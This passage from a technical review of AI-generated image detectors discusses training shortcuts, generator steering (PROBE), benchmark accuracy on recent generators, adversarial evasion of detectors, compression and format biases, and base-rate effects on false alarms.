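Training on the new fakes gave far better results on two of the collections and about equal results on two others. Shiohara and Yamasaki suspect that blending two people produces some clumsy fakes that are so easy to spot that the network learns little from them. Adding two-person blends to the new fakes lowered the result on Celeb-DF to 89.36%, which fits their explanation.

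The detector learns to find the flaws that the developer adds to the training images, and different collections have different flaws. When Shiohara and Yamasaki left out the changes to colour and sharpness, the AUC fell to 70.68% on Celeb-DF but rose to 88.31% on FFIW. Leaving out the resizing and shifting instead lowered the AUC on FFIW to 74.69%. No single set of changes was best for every collection, although the full set had the best average.

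The detector that looks for joins reached an AUC of only 69.11% on StyleGAN faces, because an entirely generated image has no join. The ProGAN-trained detector recognised StyleGAN images well but struggled with face swaps. A developer who expects both entirely generated images and face swaps would need to train on both kinds.

### Steering a generator towards the detector's mistakes

An image generator with default settings produces only some of the images it could make. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, argue that detectors generalise badly because their training images cover so little of this range. Their method, PROBE, changes a generator so that it makes more of the fakes that a particular detector misses.

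PROBE begins with a detector already trained on photographs and on images from Stable Diffusion. The detector acts as a critic, scoring each new picture, and PROBE uses the gradient of the score to change the generator so that its pictures score as more real. A GAN's discriminator guides its generator in much the same way, but PROBE keeps the critic fixed during this stage.

Cao and colleagues don't retrain the whole generator. They freeze its weights and attach a small trainable add-on called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, to its attention layers. LoRA adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to a large table of weights:

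$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000 and the add-on has a rank of 128, $B$ is 1,000 by 128 and $A$ is 128 by 1,000, so training adjusts 256,000 numbers instead of a million. Cao and colleagues used a rank of 128, but ranks as low as 16 worked nearly as well.

For each caption, the program starts from random noise and makes a picture $x'$ with the steered generator. It also makes a picture $x$ from the same noise and caption with the original generator. The loss for the add-on is

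$$L = -\log\big(1 - p(\text{fake}\mid x')\big) + \lambda\,\big\|\gamma(x') - \gamma(x)\big\|^2$$

The first term rewards pictures that fool the detector. It is 3.00 when the detector gives a picture a 95% probability of being fake, and 0.51 when the probability is 40%. The second term keeps the pictures realistic. $\gamma$ is a list of visual features from a fixed image network, and the term grows as the steered picture drifts from the original. Without this term, the generator could fool the detector with damaged pictures that wouldn't fool anyone else. Cao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.

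Stable Diffusion makes each picture in 35 denoising steps. Backpropagating through all of them would take too much memory, so the program backpropagates through only a few. It goes through 20,000 captions once and saves the pictures along the way, so the collection includes early pictures that it barely steered and later ones that it steered much further.

In the second stage, Cao and colleagues fine-tune the detector with all of these pictures labelled as fake. They add an equal number of photographs with matching captions, so that the new material contains both classes. Each training step uses one batch from the detector's original training set and one from the new set:

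$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-w)\,L_{\text{original}} + w\,L_{\text{new}}$$

With $w$ at 0.5, old and new images count equally. Keeping the old ones probably stops the detector from forgetting earlier fakes, a problem Pathak and Dufour observed. The ResNet-50 detector's accuracy on ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 images fell only from 99.8% to 99.4%.

The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on real images and on fakes. The second detector used DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision transformer. The detector's original fakes were photographs that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had reconstructed.

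| Benchmark | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 with PROBE | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with PROBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenImage | 72.6% | 78.4% | 86.8% | 96.8% |
| AIGI-Quality-Paradox | 64.8% | 87.7% | 87.9% | 92.9% |
| Synthbuster | 65.4% | 79.1% | 91.9% | 97.5% |
| Chameleon | 58.6% | 74.0% | 77.0% | 86.6% |
| SynthWildX | 60.1% | 75.6% | 93.5% | 96.4% |
| WildRF | 66.8% | 81.3% | 92.9% | 96.9% |
| AIGI-Bench | 56.4% | 70.4% | 81.7% | 89.9% |
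| Average | 63.5% | 78.1% | 87.4% | 93.9% |

The average gains were 14.6 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 6.5 for DINOv2, which are large for a method that needs no images from any other generator. For ResNet-50, the two stages took a moderate 31 hours of GPU time. Generating 20,000 ordinary images would have taken about 20 hours, and the steering added about five.

Some of the gain came from having more training images. On five of the benchmarks, adding ordinary Stable Diffusion images raised ResNet-50's average from 62.9% to 67.5%, while PROBE raised it to 76.0%, so steering accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. Removing the realism term lowered the average over all seven benchmarks to 74.7%.

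The reported gains may be slightly too high. Cao and colleagues measured accuracy on "all datasets" after each pass through the training data and used the results to decide when to stop training. If "all datasets" included the test benchmarks, as the wording suggests, they chose the stopping point partly based on test accuracy.

Further rounds improved the average only slightly. When they steered the generator against the improved ResNet-50 and fine-tuned again, the average rose by 1.3 points, and a third round added 0.7. They suggest that this is because later rounds produce pictures similar to those from the first. With the same total number of pictures, but drawn from three versions of Stable Diffusion, a single round reached 80.2%, about the same as three rounds with one version.

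Cao and colleagues measured accuracy on fakes from other generators, whereas Nguyen and colleagues searched for new fooling images after each round. Accuracy on other generators' fakes can level off while the steered generator still produces images that the detector misclassifies, so the small gains don't mean that the detector had become hard to fool.

PROBE also helped much more with some generators than with others. ResNet-50's accuracy on Stable Diffusion XL in AIGI-Quality-Paradox rose from 62.2% to 93.9%, but its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 49.4% on BigGAN and from 49.0% to 46.9% on Adobe's Firefly in Synthbuster. BigGAN's images have a grid-like pattern in their frequencies that the steered pictures lack, so the detector had little chance to learn it from them. DINOv2's accuracy on BigGAN rose from 80.2% to 95.0%, so a stronger starting network can make up for some gaps in the training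 images.

### Accuracy on newer generators

The generators named in those benchmarks don't include recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 or Google's Nano Banana Pro. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested 12 detectors on images from both. Accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 76.4% on GPT-Image-2 and from 28.2% to 95.2% on Nano Banana Pro. Random guessing would get 50%.

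The study tested three detectors, both as released and after retraining on another collection. That collection contained no images from the generators in the table.

| Generator | RINE, released → retrained | SPAI, released → retrained | B-Free, released → retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 81.6% → 70.7% | 84.8% → 60.6% | 98.9% → 94.9% |
| Flux | 62.4% → 82.6% | 71.1% → 85.3% | 78.8% → 92.5% |
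| Nano Banana Pro | 53.4% → 80.2% | 60.3% → 88.9% | 92.9% → 95.2% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 45.0% → 64.4% | 71.0% → 69.3% | 60.2% → 63.2% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 50.4% → 68.3% | 62.9% → 71.9% | 72.1% → 76.4% |

Retraining helped with most of the newer generators, but all three detectors became worse at recognising Stable Diffusion 1.3. A developer who replaces the training images to keep up with new generators can therefore make a detector worse at recognising older generators' images, which are still in circulation. B-Free's results also show that success on one generator is a poor guide to success on another. The retrained version missed few Nano Banana Pro images but made nearly five times as many errors on GPT-Image-2.

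Processing makes detection even harder. In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 1.43 million images using 42 generators, including Nano Banana 2. They had a model describe each real photograph, turned the description into a prompt and gave it to several generators, so the fakes show much the same subjects as the photographs. They also applied the same limits on image characteristics to real and fake images so that neither class was consistently sharper or more attractive.

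The most difficult test used high-quality fakes and photographs that were closely matched in content and appearance. Each image then went through one to five kinds of processing, such as compression, noise, colour changes and invisible watermarks. The best conventional detector tested without retraining had an AUC of 0.550, barely better than chance. The best one trained on REALIS reached 0.752, so it would still rank a random fake and a random photograph in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

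Much of the difficulty comes from image processing. After training on REALIS, one of the detectors, DIRE, had an AUC of 0.973 on the ordinary test set but 0.779 on processed versions of the same images. The training had included simple changes such as blurring and JPEG compression, but the test added other kinds of processing. Across the benchmark, most of the extra errors were real photographs that detectors classified as fake. This is a serious problem for news organisations and social networks, because people routinely compress, resize and edit genuine photographs.

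The choice of generator affected AUC more than content matching did. Detectors that had not trained on REALIS averaged an AUC of 0.826 on the whole pool of images. Their average fell to 0.809 on the most closely matched images, and to 0.723 on the subset of those from the hardest generators. The whole pool already had similar subjects in both classes, though, so these figures understate how much a detector could gain when the subjects differ between classes.

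An obvious way to improve detectors is to train them on images from more generators. Gushchin and colleagues cite an earlier project that collected images from 4,803 generators and found that detectors generalised better as the number and variety of generators grew.

Detectors trained mostly on photographs also encounter other kinds of images. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, used GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2 to make receipts, tables, web pages and documents as well as natural scenes. Some of their fakes are real images in which the generator changed only a detail, such as the text on a receipt. Existing detectors performed worse on these images, partly because they rely on texture and noise, while the signs of forgery in a document may be uneven letter strokes or broken table lines. The paper's own detector analyses texture and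 structure separately and weights each to suit the image, which gave more stable results.

### Deliberate evasion

Carlini and Farid altered fakes specifically to fool the ProGAN-trained detector, which none of the tests above did. With full access to the detector, they lowered its AUC from above 0.95 to 0.0005 using changes that people couldn't see. This is much worse than guessing, because the detector rated almost every altered fake as more genuine than the real photographs. Even with no access to the detector, they lowered its AUC to 0.22.

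One of Carlini and Farid's examples was the profile picture of Andrew Walz, a fictitious candidate for the US Congress invented by a 17-year-old student, who used a face from StyleGAN2. The detector gave the original picture an 87% probability of being fake. After an invisible change, it gave the picture a 99% probability of being real. Carlini and Farid could also make real photographs look fake to the detector, although this took larger changes. Someone could use that to discredit a genuine picture.

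Later detectors have the same problem. *RAID* (2025) tested seven and found that they generally lacked robustness, even those that were very accurate on unaltered images. Images that fooled one detector usually fooled others of a similar design, so a group of detectors with different designs would probably be harder to evade than several versions of one.

Some detectors are not trained on fakes. They compress and reconstruct a picture with the autoencoder from a generator such as Stable Diffusion. The autoencoder usually reconstructs the generator's own pictures more accurately than photographs, so a small reconstruction error suggests a fake. In August 2026, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer showed in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* that invisible changes to a fake can make this error unreliable. The same altered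 images fooled all three detectors studied, even after ordinary processing such as compression.

There is little evidence about how well adversarial training, the obvious remedy, protects detectors. Cao and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained a ResNet-50 detector on adversarially altered Stable Diffusion images that kept the label "fake". Its average balanced accuracy on five benchmarks was 70.6%, compared with 67.5% after training on the unaltered versions. Adversarial training helped the detector recognise fakes from other generators, but the test images were unaltered, so the result doesn't show whether the detector became harder to evade.

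It is also unknown how much adversarial training would lower a detector's ordinary accuracy, but detectors might lose more than object classifiers do. In Carlini and Farid's tests, fooling the detector took changes less than a sixteenth as large as those needed to fool an object classifier of the same design. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes to the pixels, but the traces that separate a good fake from a photograph are also small. Changing every pixel by 8/255 leaves the outline of a dog visible but may erase a generator's faint texture.

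## What a detector uses to tell real images from fake ones

Like spoof detectors for faces, detectors of AI-generated images can learn shortcuts, including accidental differences in how the developers collected and saved the real and fake files. As a result, a detector can label images "real" or "fake" using criteria quite different from those its developers intended.

### Photographs saved as JPEGs and fakes saved as PNGs

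GenImage, one of the benchmarks Cao and colleagues used to test PROBE, has an accidental difference of this kind. Its real images are ImageNet photographs stored as JPEGs, which discard fine detail to save space, while its fakes are PNGs, which keep every pixel exactly. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists six common datasets with this mismatch and shows that detectors trained on GenImage learn from it.

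Compressing GenImage's fakes made detectors classify many of them as real. The detectors may have learned to associate compression with real images, or compression may have destroyed the traces that the generators left. A second test separated these explanations by using uncompressed photographs of faces, which had no generator traces to lose. A ResNet-50 trained on Midjourney's fakes correctly classified 80.45% of these photographs as real, 94.84% after light compression, and 100% after heavy compression. Compressing a photograph adds no evidence that it came from a camera, so the detector had evidently learned to treat compression as a sign of a real image.

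GenImage's fakes also come in four fixed sizes, while its photographs vary in size. The detectors resize every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so a picture's original size affects its fine texture after resizing. A detector trained on BigGAN's fakes, which are 128 pixels across, recognised most photographs as real but was less accurate on very small ones.

Grommelt and colleagues then retrained the detectors with both differences removed. They kept only photographs with a JPEG quality setting of 96 and sides of roughly 450 to 550 pixels. They took the fakes from generators that produce images of 512 by 512 pixels and compressed them at the same setting. This reduced the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but average accuracy across GenImage's eight generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74% for ResNet-50 and from 74.09% to 85.83% for Swin-T, a transformer.

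The original detectors did worse even though the format difference was still present in their test images. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that diffusion models trained on JPEG photographs also imitate the marks of compression. If so, a detector might learn to tell real compression marks from one generator's imitations, which wouldn't help it detect images from other generators.

Accuracy fell by about seven percentage points in one case, when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion's fakes were tested on those from Wukong, another generator that produces images of 512 by 512 pixels. The shared size probably explained some of their earlier success on this supposedly unfamiliar generator. Researchers who use GenImage now often compress its fakes before testing, as Cao and colleagues did.

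Similar mismatches still turn up in new work. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test collection in which all the real images share one set of JPEG compression settings and all the fakes share another, so a program could separate the two classes from the file headers alone. One detector's AUC on this collection was 0.9961, but according to the paper, the difference in compression may account for an unknown part of that score.

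### How compression can come to mean "real" or "fake"

In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) trained three detectors on the same 800 photographs and 800 fakes with matching subjects. They compressed images from both classes by random amounts for the first detector, only the photographs for the second, and only the fakes for the third. They then compressed new images at a range of quality settings and measured how much each detector's estimated probability that an image was fake changed on average.

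| Images compressed during training | Change for real images | Change for fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both classes | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only the photographs | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only the fakes | +0.62 | +0.25 |

Compression made the second detector rate every kind of image as more real and the third rate every kind as more fake, although both had trained on the same pictures. A fake could therefore get past the second detector if it was saved as a JPEG.

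Ricker and colleagues distinguish this bias from a lack of robustness. If compression only erased useful traces, the detector would become less certain about both classes, scoring real images as more fake and fake images as more real. If the scores for both classes move in the same direction, the detector has learned to associate compression with one label. The usual robustness test compresses both classes equally and reports only accuracy, so it would give similar results for the second and third detectors.

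A detector can also learn to recognise traces left by a step in the generation process. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) passed real photographs through a generator's autoencoder without adding any generated content, and a detector classified 91% as fake.

### Making each fake from a matching photograph

A developer can prevent accidental differences between real and fake images by making each fake from a real photograph in the training set, so that the two have the same subject, size and processing. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues did this in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024), using a version of Stable Diffusion that normally fills in a missing part of a picture. They gave it complete photographs with no part marked as missing, and it regenerated each whole picture with the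 same content.

They also had the generator replace one object in each photograph with another. In some of these fakes, they restored the original pixels around the new object, so only the object was generated. In total, they made 309,102 fakes from 51,517 photographs. Their detector, B-Free, is a large vision transformer with all its layers trained on these images.

The table shows how the choice of fake training images affected B-Free's average results on images from seven generators and three social network collections. Every version was also trained on blurred and compressed images.

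| Fakes used in training | AUC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from a text description of each photograph | 93.5% | 61.9% |
| Regenerated from the photograph itself | 94.7% | 81.4% |
| Regenerated, plus replaced objects | 98.0% | 92.2% |
| The same, plus more varied replacements and other alterations | 99.3% | 96.4% |

Regenerating the photographs raised accuracy by 19.5 percentage points but AUC by only 1.2. The detector trained on described photographs therefore already ranked fakes above real images almost as well as the one trained on regenerated photographs, but its 50% threshold did not suit the new images. Matching the content mostly fixed this threshold problem, while replacing objects improved the ranking more.

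Guillaro and colleagues also trained an existing detector, RINE, on three datasets. Its accuracy was 65.0% when trained on ProGAN's images, 75.7% on those from an early diffusion model and 83.2% on the matched pairs. Matching may not explain the whole gain, since Stable Diffusion 2.1 also resembles the generators in the test more than ProGAN does.

Even when real and fake images are perfectly matched, the fakes contain only the traces of the process that made them. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) therefore makes two fakes from each photograph, one with an autoencoder and one with a GAN that restores images. Guillaro and colleagues expected B-Free to fail on generators that work in a completely different way.

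B-Free did badly on several newer generators in *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026). FakeBench, one part of this benchmark, pairs photographs with fakes from seven recent generators. B-Free recognised about 90% of the photographs but fewer than 1% of the fakes from GPT-Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. Its balanced accuracy on GPT-Image 2 was 44.9%, compared with 72.1% in another 2026 test. The choice and preparation of test images therefore also matter a great deal.

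Jiang and colleagues then retrained B-Free on photographs and pictures from a newer generator, Qwen-Image. Its accuracy rose from 52.7% to 91.8% on FakeBench but fell from 88.6% to 54.5% on four collections of images from the web. The retrained detector may have learned a new shortcut based on image size. Real images in DailyBench average 512 by 512 pixels and fakes 777 by 774, and a similar difference in the new training data would have helped on FakeBench but not elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

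### "Real" as the default answer

Ojha, Li and Lee found in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023) that the ProGAN-trained detector did little better than chance on images from newer kinds of generator because it labelled almost everything "real".

| Source of the fakes | Real images classified correctly | Fakes classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
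| CycleGAN | 98.64% | 62.91% |
| GauGAN | 99.4% | 59.1% |
| Latent diffusion | 99.61% | 3.05% |
| Guided diffusion | 99.14% | 4.67% |
| DALL-E | 99.61% | 4.9% |

Ojha and colleagues also plotted how the detector's second-to-last layer represented four groups of images. ProGAN's fakes formed one tight cluster. A second, much looser cluster mixed the other three groups: the photographs used to train ProGAN, a diffusion model's fakes and that model's training photographs. The detector had learned what ProGAN's fakes have in common and treated everything else as real.

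A simplified detector shows why training can stop there. Suppose it measures only the strength $t$ of ProGAN's repeating pattern, from 0 for none to 1 for a typical ProGAN image, and calculates

$$p(\text{fake}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(10t-5)}}$$

A ProGAN image then gets a 99.3% probability of being fake, and a photograph gets 0.7%. The loss is about 0.007 for each, so further training changes the detector very little. The detector can reach this loss without learning anything about photographs, such as how camera sensors produce noise or how lenses blur edges. A diffusion image without the pattern has a $t$ of 0, so it gets the same 0.7% as a photograph. Ojha and colleagues found that the diffusion images they examined lacked the repeating patterns found in GAN images.

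A "fake" result from the detector is therefore more informative than a "real" one. In a collection with equal numbers of photographs and latent diffusion images, about 89% of its "fake" results would be correct, but only 51% of its "real" results. A "real" result means little more than that the detector didn't find the traces it learned to detect.

Ojha and colleagues addressed this by using features from a frozen CLIP encoder, which had not been trained to separate real images from fakes. They gave each new image the label of its nearest neighbour in the training set. An image therefore counts as real only if it resembles a particular real photograph more than any fake, not merely because it lacks a pattern. With ProGAN still the only source of fakes in training, this method raised accuracy on the newer kinds of generator by 25.9 percentage points. UnivFD, which replaces the nearest-neighbour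 rule with a small trained classifier, raised it by 23.4 points.

But the default to "real" returned with later generators. On FakeBench, UnivFD recognised about 99% of the photographs and under 3% of each generator's fakes. Of the 16 existing detectors in that test, 13 were more accurate on photographs than on fakes. The other three leaned towards "fake", and one of them, LOTA, classified more than 90% of the photographs as fake. The default depends on which class was easier to recognise in training and on how the new images differ from the training images.

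### Removing detail from both kinds of image

If generators left only a few fine patterns, blurring or shrinking the images would remove every difference between real and fake. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (Rafi, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested this by altering both kinds of image in the same way and training new classifiers on them. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that no detectable difference remained.

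The real images came from four collections: handwritten digits, two sets of faces (CelebA and FFHQ), and the ImageNet photographs in GenImage. The fakes came from several kinds of generator, including GANs and diffusion models, but the newest generators date from about 2022.

As a control, the researchers randomly divided the real digits into two groups and labelled one of them fake. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, so the classifiers could not exploit a flaw in how the researchers split or processed the data. The classifiers could also detect small differences. Their accuracy exceeded 90% when the second group contained real digits with a barely visible blur or a little noise.

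For GenImage, the researchers cropped the photographs to squares, resized every image to 256 by 256 pixels and saved both classes as PNGs. This removes the obvious differences in size and format, but it may leave traces of the photographs' earlier JPEG compression and of the different amounts of resizing.

The table gives the accuracy of the new classifiers after both kinds of image had been shrunk. Where the researchers tried several classifiers, it shows the best result.

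| Real images | Source of the fakes | 16 × 16 pixels | 4 × 4 pixels | 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces | DCGAN | 99.8% | 90.5% | 54.1% |
| FFHQ faces | StyleGAN2 | 86.2% | 58.4% | 52.6% |
| FFHQ faces | VD-VAE | 91.9% | 69.3% | 57.0% |
| FFHQ faces | Latent diffusion | 73.7% | 58.1% | 54.7% |
| GenImage | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 91.1% | 80.9% | 68.6% |
| GenImage | Midjourney | 78.4% | 69.1% | 58.7% |

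At 4 by 4 pixels, accuracy was fairly close to chance for two of the three FFHQ generators, but still about 90% for CelebA and 81% for Stable Diffusion. With a single pixel, the detector still classified 68.6% of the Stable Diffusion test set correctly. One pixel contains only a colour, so the fakes must have differed from the photographs in colour or brightness. This difference may partly reflect which photographs ImageNet contains, and not only the generator's failure to imitate photographs.

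Even the lowest score in the table probably reflects a real difference. The FFHQ tests used 28,000 images, so guessing would rarely score more than about 0.6 percentage points above or below 50%.

A 4 by 4 pixel patch from the centre of the full-sized picture was enough to identify StyleGAN2's faces with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 58.4% for a whole face shrunk to the same number of pixels. The patch preserves fine texture, while the shrunken face preserves only the broad arrangement of light and colour, so texture was far more useful for detecting this generator's faces.

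Rafi and colleagues also removed the texture and colour while keeping the shapes. They reduced each FFHQ face to the positions of 68 points, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. Classifiers trained only on these positions were 75.0% to 78.3% accurate, depending on the generator. Accuracy was 67.8% to 76.1% with maps that showed only which areas were hair, skin, eyes and so on. The generators therefore made small errors in the arrangement of facial features as well as in the surfaces of the faces.

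These experiments show that usable clues exist at every scale, from neighbouring pixels to the layout of a face. Each classifier was trained from scratch on images with the other clues removed, so the results don't show which clues an existing detector uses. A detector trained on full-sized pictures gains little from learning the positions of eyes and mouths if texture alone gives it nearly perfect accuracy. A developer could train one on shrunken images or face maps to make it rely on clues that survive compression, but it would be less accurate. It isn't known whether such clues would carry over to new generators, since Rafi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each generator.

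### The expected share of fakes

A detector also learns how common fakes are in its training data. For an ideal classifier, the odds that image $x$ is fake are

$$\frac{p(\text{fake}\mid x)}{p(\text{real}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{p(x\mid \text{fake})}{p(x\mid \text{real})}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of fakes in training. The last fraction is the evidence from the image itself, and the one before it is the expectation that the classifier starts with. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the classifier's answer is simply $\pi$.

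Jiang and colleagues used this to counteract the tendency to answer "real". They put more fakes than photographs into each training batch, and a ratio of five to three gave the best balance between the two classes. Suppose an ideal classifier trained on equal numbers gives a picture a 40% probability of being fake. Training with the five-to-three ratio multiplies the odds by five-thirds, which raises the probability to 53% and changes the answer from "real" to "fake".

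They tested the method on Chameleon, one of the collections of images from the web. In their own detector, accuracy on fakes rose from 89.18% to 93.46%, while accuracy on photographs fell from 96.34% to 94.33%. In three existing detectors, including B-Free, accuracy on fakes rose by four to five percentage points with almost no loss on photographs. The extra fakes may therefore have made those detectors better at telling fakes from photographs, as well as more likely to label any image fake. However, unequal numbers of real and fake images can't be the original cause of the bias toward "real", since it remained when the batches contained equal numbers of each.

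The best share of fakes in the training data also depends on how common fakes will be in use. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images. In a test with equal numbers of each, 95% of its alarms are correct. But suppose a website receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are fake. The detector catches 95 of the fakes but flags 495 of the 9,900 real images, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct while it still catches 95% of fakes, it could wrongly flag no more than about 1% of real images.

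The new sampling method looks less favourable under the same calculation. With the error rates Jiang and colleagues measured for their own detector on Chameleon, about 20% of its alarms on this website would be correct without the method and 14% with it. With the method, the detector would catch about four more of the 100 fakes but wrongly flag about 200 more photographs.
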